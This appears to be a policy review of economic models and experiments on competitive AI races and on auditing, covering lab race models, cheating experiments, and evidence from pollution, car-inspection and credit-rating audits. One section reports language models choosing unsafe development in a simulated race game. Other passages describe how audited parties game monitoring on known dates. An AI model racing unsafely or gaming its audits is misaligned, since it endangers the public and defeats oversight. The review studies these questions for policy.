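Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to let an outside evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, track their internal progress. Rivals would then learn of a speed-up before deployment. In this version of the model, a hidden capability causes no danger until the firm deploys it. That leaves out accidents inside the company, which are one of the main reasons to inspect internal AI models.

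### A race with numbers attached

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate how much competition speeds up AI developers. The model follows three labs through a "takeoff period", from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three. If there is no catastrophe, labs that arrive earlier have better odds of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

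In Gan's model, three racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Each uses 50% of its computing power for capability research. A common rule that sets the same share for all three, chosen to maximise their combined payoff, cuts it to 0.06%. This stretches the period to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6%. Labs doing so little research can finish in 69 months only because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months.

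Much of this comes from assumptions:

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe under racing | Taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| Three labs; prize worth half the industry's final value; 3% annual discount rate | The number of labs from the same example; the rest assumed by Gan |
| Racing labs spend 50% of computing power on capability research | Imposed by Gan |
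| A one-year lead multiplies the odds by 2.5 | Fitted so that racing labs choose the 50% share |
| 69 months and a 6% chance under a common rule | Calculated from the inputs above |

Gan takes an 18-month race and its level of danger as given, then calculates how much more slowly the same labs would go if a rule bound them all. If a head start counted for half as much, the race would take 29 months and carry a 49% risk. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%, labs would not choose the 50% share, however strong the competition. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, although those estimates don't assume such a fast takeoff.

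Gan also separates the reasons for racing. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for receiving their profits a month later. A racing lab requires a reduction of at least 8.3 points. Of that, 0.25 points again make up for the delayed profits, 0.5 arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, and the remaining 7.5 or so come from the contest for the prize.

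The contest's share of the actual risk is harder to measure, because the contest and labs' failure to count all the danger they create multiply each other's effects. The share therefore depends on which cause is removed first. If the prize stopped depending on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule achieves. But if labs first had to count all the danger they create, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards would account for only 39% of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%, or 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. I would not put much weight on any one of these percentages, but in every case competition for the prize is a substantial cause of the speed.

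One lab slowing down alone lowers the risk of catastrophe much less than a rule that binds all three. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of what the common rule would achieve.

Gan applied the model to the White House Accord, whose audits cover safety controls and set no limit on speed. In the model, such audits do not slow the race, because a lab still gains as much as before by arriving early, but they can reduce the danger. If audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But the labs would respond to the lower danger by racing harder and putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4%.

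In Gan's model, labs choose their research share once and can't react to one another later. The model therefore can't represent audits that let rivals learn when a lab has sped up, which is how outside evaluators help in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Gan's pessimism about the Accord applies to safety audits whose results stay private, which the Accord as signed permits.

### Whether rivals should know more about each other

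*Racing to the Precipice*, the oldest of these models, finds that disaster becomes more likely when teams know how their skills compare. When nobody knows who is ahead, cutting a little safety only slightly improves a team's chance of winning. When both teams know that they are nearly level, a small cut decides the race. With two teams and full enmity, the leader chooses only as much safety as its lead in skill, because if it chose more, the other team could overtake it by taking weaker precautions. The average lead is one third when μ = 1, so the chance of disaster is 67%, compared with 50% when the teams know nothing about skill levels.

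Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion because their firms see what rivals are doing and can change speed in response. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams learn how skilled everyone is and then make one irrevocable choice, so a team can't punish a rival for cutting safety or reward it for restraint. A public ranking that shows two companies nearly tied is closer to what Armstrong's teams learn, while a report that a company has kept to an agreed pace is closer to what Fudenberg and Koh's firms see. An auditor might be able to provide such a report without publishing how strong each company's unreleased model is.

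An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that cannot restart once they stop, and that suspect their rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. Each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, racing forever can be an equilibrium even between firms that trust each other completely, because a firm that stops may wait too long for its rival to follow.

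Shortening the delay helps a firm that is willing to stop first. But it also reduces what a firm loses by racing until it sees its rival stop, and if both firms wait for that, neither stops. In the paper's numerical example, firms that see only an 8% chance that their rival is rational can still agree to stop together when news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. When it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Stopping becomes workable again only when news takes less than 0.6 units. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none, at least between rivals who deeply distrust each other and cannot restart once they have stopped. Developers can restart, so the September model is more realistic on this point.

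Gan considers the extreme case in which every lab immediately publishes all its capability research. No lab can then get ahead, so they stop racing and slow to the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and publishing would also help foreign competitors, whom the model omits.

### When competition pays for safety

Competition can also increase safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its model in a customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. The agencies can train the model further to prevent such errors, and the provider can do some of that training for all of them and charge more for access.

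An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can win business from its rivals. Its gain is mostly offset by its rivals' losses, so competing agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. With five agencies whose services are partial substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a small reduction in accident costs is worth 2.3 times as much to the agency that makes it as to the industry. If doubling the safety data halves the avoidable cost of accidents, each agency aims for about 1.5 times as much safety training as the industry would choose collectively.

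The effect is weaker further up the supply chain. The provider must bargain over its fees and captures only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies, so it may spend too little on it. Competition also reduces the agencies' profits, which lowers the return on safety. When there are only a few agencies, adding another can lower total investment in safety.

Tsoy's result is compatible with the race models because the competitors and the harms are different. The agencies compete as customers of a single provider, and Tsoy covers rivalry between providers only briefly, in an appendix. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and considers ordinary errors, which a business can notice and has to pay for. In the race models, a developer that cuts safety gets ahead while everyone shares the danger. A travel agency has good reason to pay for a chatbot that doesn't mislead its customers,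 but much less reason to pay for a test of whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon, since the resulting disaster would hurt its competitors just as badly.

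## Experiments on competition, time pressure and auditing

Race models predict what rivals would do if they calculated carefully or copied whoever was winning. Experiments can test whether people behave that way, because the experimenter sets the prize and the risks and records every choice.

### People in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited players through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They paired strangers and asked each to run an imaginary company in a technology race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and immediately earned more points. From the fifth round on, every round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead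 at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

At the end of the race, only a winner risked a setback, which would wipe out all their points from the game. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had played unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing all their points.

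These payoffs make it hard for both players to keep playing safe. In a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, two players who always play safe can expect 59 points each. But a player who makes one unsafe move against a rival who always plays safe wins by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one unsafe move in nine carries only a 10% risk, so that player can expect 99 points. The rival can restore the tie by making an unsafe move too.

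| Maximum risk | Expected points each, both always safe | Expected points each, both always unsafe | Expected points from one unsafe move against a safe rival | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

At a maximum of 10%, two players who always rush do slightly better than two who never do, so unsafe play in that version isn't a failure to cooperate. At 60% and 90%, unsafe play leaves the pair much worse off, yet players chose it more than half the time.

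Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions. They expected players to be safer at a maximum of 90% than at 60%. They also expected unsafe play to depend on each player's taste for risk, which they measured beforehand by offering a choice of six gambles. But players took almost exactly the same risks at 60% and 90%, and their choice of gamble did not reliably predict how they played.

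The experimenters added the 10% version after seeing the first results. Its players acted less safely, but they also took part later, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. In the main regression, which adjusts for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks, the difference in safety was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Copying a rival and falling behind

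When the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked at how players reacted to events during the race. Their main regression covers 2,888 choices by 338 players, from the second round onwards. For a player in an average position who had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just done so. That would raise a 50% chance of playing unsafe to about 66%. Copying makes sense given the payoffs, because a rival who has gained half a step will win unless the other player catches up.

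The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just played safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and only when the regression controlled for the player's first move. By contrast, among players who had just made an unsafe move, those in the lead were more likely to make another.

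All these findings are exploratory, because the researchers chose what to look for after seeing the data. Anyone who tries enough comparisons will find some that look significant by chance, and the usual 5% threshold doesn't account for how many were tried. An exploratory result can't confirm the prediction it suggests, but it is a good reason to record that prediction and then test it in a new experiment.

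The evidence for copying is stronger than for most exploratory results, since people also tend to copy each other in other repeated games, such as the prisoner's dilemma. But the size of the effect depends on the method. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a type of regression that allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play. In a regression of this type, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of a player moving unsafely by only 1.3, and the result narrowly missed significance.

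No one assigned the rival's moves at random either. Two players in the same race share a history, so both may be reacting to an earlier round rather than to each other. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by pairing people with a computer that plays unsafe in randomly chosen rounds.

The design also leaves out two things that matter for AI. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't measure how much competition increased risk-taking. And a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the race models are mostly about disasters that hurt everyone.

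### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran the same game with AI language models as the players. Both original experimenters were on the team. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The figure was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for three Gemini models. Individual people ranged from almost always safe to almost always unsafe, while most models stayed within a much narrower range.

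Some AI models followed the risk level more closely than people did. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe on nearly every move at a maximum risk of 10% and almost never at 90%. This is close to the predictions of a theoretical model of the game, which at its main setting are 99% unsafe play at 10% and 2% at 90%.

These choices are weak evidence about companies. Describing the company's executive as bold instead of cautious in one sentence of the prompt raised a model's unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, so the results depend heavily on how the researcher words the task. The models had no money at stake and no shareholders or staff to answer to. Sixty runs of one model also resemble repeated answers from one person more than decisions by sixty companies.

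The models may not even have understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. The larger models may do far better, but making a legal move doesn't prove that they understood the position. Language models might still help researchers find faults in an experiment before they pay people to take part.

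### Cheating in contests

The rules of the race game allowed unsafe development, but a company that evades an audit often has to misreport something. Experiments that give people a chance to lie are therefore closer to the decision to evade an audit.

Schwieren and Weichselbaumer (2007), in *Does competition enhance performance or cheating?*, asked 65 students in Barcelona to solve computer mazes for half an hour and write down how many they had finished. Some earned €0.30 per maze. Others competed in groups of six, where only the person with the highest total was paid for the mazes, at €1.80 each. A hidden program recorded the screens and showed who had inflated their total or used the game's automatic solver.

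Competition made little difference overall. Twelve of the 32 students on the flat rate cheated, as did 14 of the 33 in the contest. But students who solved few mazes seemed to respond strongly:

| | Cheated on the flat rate | Cheated in the contest |
|---|---|---|
| Students who solved fewer mazes | 4 of 14 | 10 of 17 |
| Students who solved more mazes | 8 of 18 | 4 of 16 |

This fits the idea that people cheat when they can't win honestly, but the groups are very small. Schwieren and Weichselbaumer also sorted students by the number of mazes they solved during the experiment. A student who planned to inflate the total had less reason to try to solve the mazes, so cheating may have caused some of the low scores.

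The finding may not carry over to closely matched rivals. Schwieren and Weichselbaumer point to elite sport, where a little cheating can decide who wins and top performers have been caught doping. Frontier developers that sell similar products are closer to that situation than to an experiment in which students differed widely in their skill at mazes.

*Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty* (Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan, 2014) reports a later experiment with a clearer effect. It also paid people according to the performance they reported, and a winner-take-all contest increased dishonesty and reduced the work people did. When participants could choose how they were paid, the more dishonest ones chose the contest more often. If the same is true of industries, part of the misconduct in a competitive industry comes from the people it attracts, and easing the competition would not immediately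 change them.

Bonuses for reaching a target can tempt people to lie, as contests can. *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* reports a word-puzzle experiment that compared such a bonus with a contest and a flat rate. People cheated significantly more under the target bonus than under either of the others, although they solved about as many puzzles under all three. Launch-date bonuses and safety thresholds could create the same temptation at an AI company, even one without rivals.

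Small experiments have produced conflicting results, so the best single guide is a much larger project by Huber, Dreber and colleagues, *Competition and moral behavior* (2023). They invited research teams to propose ways of testing whether competition makes people behave less morally, then ran 45 of the proposed experiments on about 18,000 participants. On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral. The results varied so much between designs that no single experiment, including those above, is enough to predict the size of the effect in a new setting.

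### Decisions under time pressure

The best-known evidence that haste makes people dishonest is *Honesty Requires Time (and Lack of Justifications)* (Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer, 2012). Participants rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting a higher number. Those who had to answer within seconds reported higher numbers than those who could take their time. The researchers concluded that people's first impulse is to serve themselves and that honesty takes some thought.

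Each of the two experiments had only about 70 participants. Van der Cruyssen and colleagues (2020), in *Does Honesty Require Time?*, repeated the second experiment twice with preregistered plans, once with 428 people and once with 297. Neither replication found that time pressure increased cheating.

*Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis by Köbis, Shalvi and colleagues (2019), found more mixed results. It pooled experiments that pushed people to rely on intuition, through time pressure or other means. The push raised the odds of lying by nearly half when the lie hurt nobody in particular, for example because the money came from the research budget, but had no significant effect when the lie hurt a specific person. Skipping an AI test is closer to the first case, because the potential victims are usually strangers whom nobody can name in advance.

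Even a firm result about answers given in seconds would be weak evidence about a launch deadline several weeks away. Managers with three weeks have plenty of time to reflect on whether to be honest, but they may not have time to run another test or repair a safeguard. That shortage would affect an honest company too.

### The auditing trial in Gujarat

Laboratory experiments mostly study people who might cheat, but a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat changed the position of the auditors meant to catch them. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years on the trial, which covered 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories.

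Gujarat already required these plants to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and reported to the regulator. An auditor who filed false reports could lose certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost an estimated 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

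The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this rate in advance, so it worked like the binding inspection rate that theorists of the inspection game recommend. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeat checks. Unlike a bounty for each violation, this rewarded accuracy whether or not they found one.

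Near the end of the second year, the researchers repeated readings at plants under both systems, which showed how often auditors had been lying:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles: audit readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles: repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: how much more often audits showed compliance than repeat checks did | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

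Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. The repeat checks found that 59% did. Auditors mostly invented readings slightly below the limit, which made plants look compliant but not suspiciously clean. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was more likely to report a violation at a plant under the new one. The difference was therefore not simply due to better auditors moving to the new system. Auditors are also unlikely to have become more honest just because they were better off, since a firm working under both systems had the same finances whichever plant it visited.

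Reported pollution therefore rose even though actual pollution fell. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at the plants, including those that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. The improvement came mainly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

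The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest ones and many remained over the limit. The regulator's penalties explain why the dirtiest plants responded most. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its electricity cut off in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10%. An honest report therefore exposed an extreme polluter to a much higher risk of these penalties than a moderate one. The size of the average drop in pollution also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the drop to 0.11 standard deviations.

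Reforming auditors does little about companies that avoid the audit. About three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year, under either system, although the law allowed the regulator to close them for it. Some had shut down or claimed to be exempt. Others risked closure, and the results suggest that especially dirty plants were among those that skipped the audit under the old system.

### Which part of the reform worked

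Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat checks and a higher fee as a single package, so the trial can't show what any of them would have achieved alone. There were too few plants to test each change separately.

Readings reported by auditors under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. No such jump occurred under the old system. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although every auditor under the new system became eligible at the same time, so there was no randomised comparison. The repeat checks may also have had a separate effect. When the researchers extended them to plants under the old system, audit firms that had recently been checked seem to have reported more accurately at those plants.

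Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If the fee rose without repeat checks, auditors could keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. With repeat checks but no random assignment, plants could still choose the most lenient auditor, so auditors would have a reason to be lenient. And an auditor whom the plant can't dismiss may still cut corners if the fee doesn't cover the work. This reasoning is plausible, and it implies that a government that adopted only one of the changes could not count on a proportional share of the benefit.

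### From players and factories to AI companies

The students and online players were individuals making small bets. Nobody in the AI race game could earn a bonus of more than £5, while a launch can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a frontier developer. Larger sums might increase the temptation, but they also pay for lawyers and compliance staff who can stop a reckless manager. Many people are involved in a company's decision, and these experiments can't show whether that makes them more careful or lets each assume that someone else has checked. The experiments are most useful for suggesting how one person, such as a manager who has just heard about a rival's launch, might be tempted to react.

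The Gujarat experiment is better evidence because it involved real businesses and a real regulator over two years. Its most transferable finding is that the same audit firm reported differently depending on who chose it, paid it and checked its work. None of these conditions is specific to factories, and Illinois will still let AI developers choose and pay their auditors.

The size of the improvement is much less likely to carry over to AI audits. A large gap between two readings of the same chimney, taken with the same equipment, is hard to explain innocently. But two competent auditors could honestly disagree about whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate, so a repeat check would reveal less about whether the first auditor had lied. Repeat checks would work best on narrow facts, such as whether the company ran a test on the date it claimed.

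Random assignment also requires interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, more than 30 audit firms took part each year, and a plant visit lasted about a day, but an AI auditor may need months to learn how a company's systems work. For complicated businesses, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. Auditors would then have to learn a new company's systems less often, but they would have more time to become friendly with the company they audit.

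The Gujarat regulator was also unusually willing and able to act. It helped design the trial and was formally involved from the start, the latter according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, which supports policy evaluations. In the year before the trial, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once as a penalty. The plants were small and medium-sized businesses, each with less than about $2 million in capital. Gujarat's industry went to court to end the audit requirement and lost. A company worth more than a trillion dollars can afford a much longer legal fight and has little to fear from a $1 million fine.

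There are so few frontier developers, however, that a regulator could check part of every audit instead of repeating a sample of them. If it repeated one audit in five, it would check only about one company a year, and the others could hope to be missed. Checking part of every audit would remove that hope and would cost little compared with the companies' revenue.

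## Observational studies of other audited industries

Regulators rarely let researchers assign auditors at random, as Gujarat's did, so most evidence about real companies comes from observational studies. These compare companies that happened to face different pressures, such as a new rival nearby or a financial target just within reach. Those companies may also differ in ways nobody measured, so ruling out other explanations is much of the work in a good study. Researchers learn most from industries with thousands of firms and countable violations.

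### Competition among checkers

New York State licenses private garages to test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price. They earn far more from servicing cars than from testing them, and an owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) asked whether garages with more rivals were more lenient.

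The study covered 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010 and counted each facility's rivals within 0.2 miles. After adjustment for location and for each car's make, model, age and mileage, each additional rival was associated with an increase of 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate. The average pass rate was 93%, so this increase equals about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise fail.

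Garages choose where to open, and cars in busy districts might be in better condition. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at which cars showed the effect. A mechanic can cheat by erasing a car's stored fault codes, but the car then has to rerun its self-checks. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 can pass with two self-checks unfinished, while newer cars can have only one unfinished, so the trick works better on older cars.

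| Group | Change in pass rate with each extra rival, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All tests | 0.09 |
| Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 | 0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About 0 |
| Established garages | 0.07 |
| Garages in their first year | 0.29 |
| Luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages | About 0 |

Better maintenance in busy districts would probably have helped newer cars too. Rivals made no difference at facilities that test only their owner's fleet and have no customers to lose. Bennett and colleagues caution that they can't prove causation, but leniency appeared where cheating was easy and customers were likely to leave.

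In Chile, the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each local market, which allows a sharper comparison. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. When a rival entered, the chance of passing the smog check at an existing firm rose from 90% to about 95%, so the share of cars it rejected fell by about half. Air pollution in those markets rose by about 20%.

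The effect was largest when a monopoly gained its first rival, and later rivals added little. This could explain the small effect in New York, where most drivers could already find a lenient garage. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many competing stations, they also found almost no effect, despite clear signs of cheating.

The main doubt about the Chilean result is timing. The government mostly added firms where the number of cars was growing, and that growth could itself have increased pollution. Pass rates also began to rise at least two quarters before the rival opened. Barahona and colleagues think existing firms, which knew about the rival a year in advance, were building a reputation for easy passes. That is plausible, but some other local change could have started the rise.

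If they are right, a market with only two AI auditors could already have a serious problem. They propose giving each market to one inspection firm, or assigning drivers to stations and charging them for switching. Either would stop drivers from shopping for a lenient inspector.

A tougher standard does not prevent evasion by itself. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately after the change.

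### Credit ratings and who pays for them

A credit rating is a judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business, but a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries where Fitch grew quickly with industries where it grew slowly.

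The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger share. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one firm in five, or one in nine when Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself over time. S&P's ratings also became less informative. Firms that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated as safer investments where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

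Becker and Milbourn's explanation is based on reputation. A strict agency loses some business today but earns trust that brings in profits later. Competition reduces those later profits, so the agency has less reason to protect its reputation.

Fitch did not enter industries at random, however. Becker and Milbourn found no link between its growth and booms in borrowing or profits, which rules out one alternative explanation. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *A Reexamination of the Effect of Fitch's Market Share on Credit Ratings*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The evidence against competition is therefore weaker for credit ratings than for vehicle inspections.

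Competition can also make a checker more careful. The rating agency Egan-Jones charges investors instead of borrowers. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, compared S&P's ratings of each firm before and after Egan-Jones began covering it, and found that they became more responsive to credit risk. Egan-Jones chose which firms to cover, so it may have picked firms whose S&P ratings would have become more responsive anyway. According to *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure*, managers also volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their company, especially when they had stronger reasons to hide it.

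The benefit does not seem to depend on Egan-Jones being more accurate than the agencies that borrowers pay. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. A rating from an agency the borrower doesn't pay may help simply because it makes a generous rating look odd by comparison.

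Competition has had mixed effects in other markets. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurance companies in which the arrival of a second rating agency made ratings more informative, and another study in which competition had good effects on stock analysts. Investors pay for analysts' work indirectly and soon learn whether a forecast was right, whereas a rating agency may judge a bond ten or twenty years before the borrower has to repay it. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that S&P and Moody's rated government debt higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after another entrant, DBRS, gained share. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

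Competition among AI auditors is therefore likely to help most when someone other than the developer pays for at least one of the opinions and when mistakes are discovered quickly. Illinois's audits will meet neither condition unless a developer's customers or insurers commission their own audits.

### Pressure on the company being checked

The race models concern competition among the inspected companies, not among their inspectors. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of carmakers that measured competition by a maker's market share and by how many similar cars a buyer could choose. The study combined these measures with emissions data from outside the laboratory, because Volkswagen had fitted devices that could detect when a car was being tested. Stronger competition was associated with more cheating, although the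 researchers had to infer the cheating from mathematical models.

A financial target can have a similar effect. Stock analysts forecast listed companies' earnings, and a company that falls slightly short can lose a great deal of value. eBay's shares dropped 22% when it missed a forecast by one cent. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether managers' efforts to avoid such shortfalls made work less safe for employees.

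Caskey and Ozel matched firms' earnings to injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration for 2002 to 2011. The sample contained 35,350 yearly records from individual worksites at 868 firms, according to a summary that Metroforensics (2017) reposted. Firms that met or just beat earnings forecasts had injury rates about 12% higher than other firms, according to *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). The extra injuries were associated with cuts in discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision, and with higher output per employee.

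Firms that comfortably beat their forecasts had fewer injuries than firms that just beat them. This is evidence against a late rush of orders as the cause, because a rush that raised both workloads and earnings should have led to even more injuries at the firms that beat their forecasts comfortably. Differences between managers are harder to rule out, since firms were not randomly assigned to land just above their forecasts. Managers who push hard for small financial gains may run less safe workplaces all year, whatever analysts expect.

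The link was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raised a company's insurance costs by more, and at firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Each of these conditions makes an injury more expensive or harder to ignore.

*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds lower injury rates at firms that more analysts follow, especially where internal governance is weak. Earnings calls at these firms also included more discussion of safety. Analysts can set targets that tempt managers to neglect safety, but they can also ask questions that restrain them. Now that Anthropic is listed, it will face both the targets and the questions.

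### Monitoring on known dates

Theorists of the inspection game recommend announcing an inspection rate in advance, but American air-quality monitoring shows why an inspector shouldn't also announce the dates. To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure airborne particles only once every six days, and it publishes the dates before each year begins. Counties that exceed the limits face stricter rules for factories and can lose federal highway money.

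In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite images to measure pollution on the five unmonitored days. Across 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013, the air contained 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and there was no gap when the air had recently been clean.

Few other explanations fit a six-day cycle, which falls on every day of the week in turn. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day. When sites closed, a gap of about 2.1% disappeared, even though the six-day calendar continued. The satellite measures a whole column of air at about 10:30 in the morning, whereas ground monitors usually average a full day near the surface. This difference makes the estimate less precise but is unlikely to create a dip every sixth day.

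It is less clear who was responsible. Factories could hardly have coordinated on their own, and they seldom saw the previous month's readings in time, but local governments did. Local governments were about 10% more likely to begin a public air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on a day when the monitor was running. This accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, but it shows that the body responsible for compliance may help to defeat the measurement. The warnings were legal, and cleaner air on one day in six was a real benefit, but it gave the EPA a false picture of the other five.

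At sites that measured every third day, the average gap was below 0.3% and too small to distinguish from zero. The EPA estimated in 1993 that daily measurement would cost about $41,000 per site a year instead of $21,000. A developer that knows when an auditor will arrive could likewise assign its best people to safety work that month. Sampling records from randomly chosen weeks would make this much less useful.

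### Relaxed enforcement in an emergency

On 26 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the EPA announced that it would relax enforcement, retroactive to 13 March, according to Foley & Lardner's *U.S. EPA Issues Enforcement Discretion Policy Addressing Coronavirus Compliance Impacts*. Companies still had to make every effort to comply, but they could generally expect no penalty for missing routine monitoring or reporting that the pandemic made impracticable. The policy ended on 31 August, after several states and environmental groups had sued, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *How regulators loosened pollution reins during early days of COVID-19* (2020). The article found that dozens of facilities around the Chesapeake Bay had received permission to skip monitoring deadlines, report late or release more pollution.

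Monitoring declined. Facilities ran about 2,000 fewer smokestack tests in March and April 2020 than in the same months of 2019, a drop of 40%, according to EDGI's *More Permission to Pollute*. SkyTruth's *EPA's temporary suspension of environmental enforcement seems to have reduced pollution reporting* (2022) also describes a fall in pollution reports.

Persico and Johnson (2021) tried to measure the effect on air pollution in *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths*. They compared counties with many sites in the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of industrial polluters, with counties that had few, before and after the announcement. Pollution rose by 11.8% in the counties with many sites relative to the others. They also linked the extra pollution to 53% more COVID-19 cases and 10.6% more deaths.

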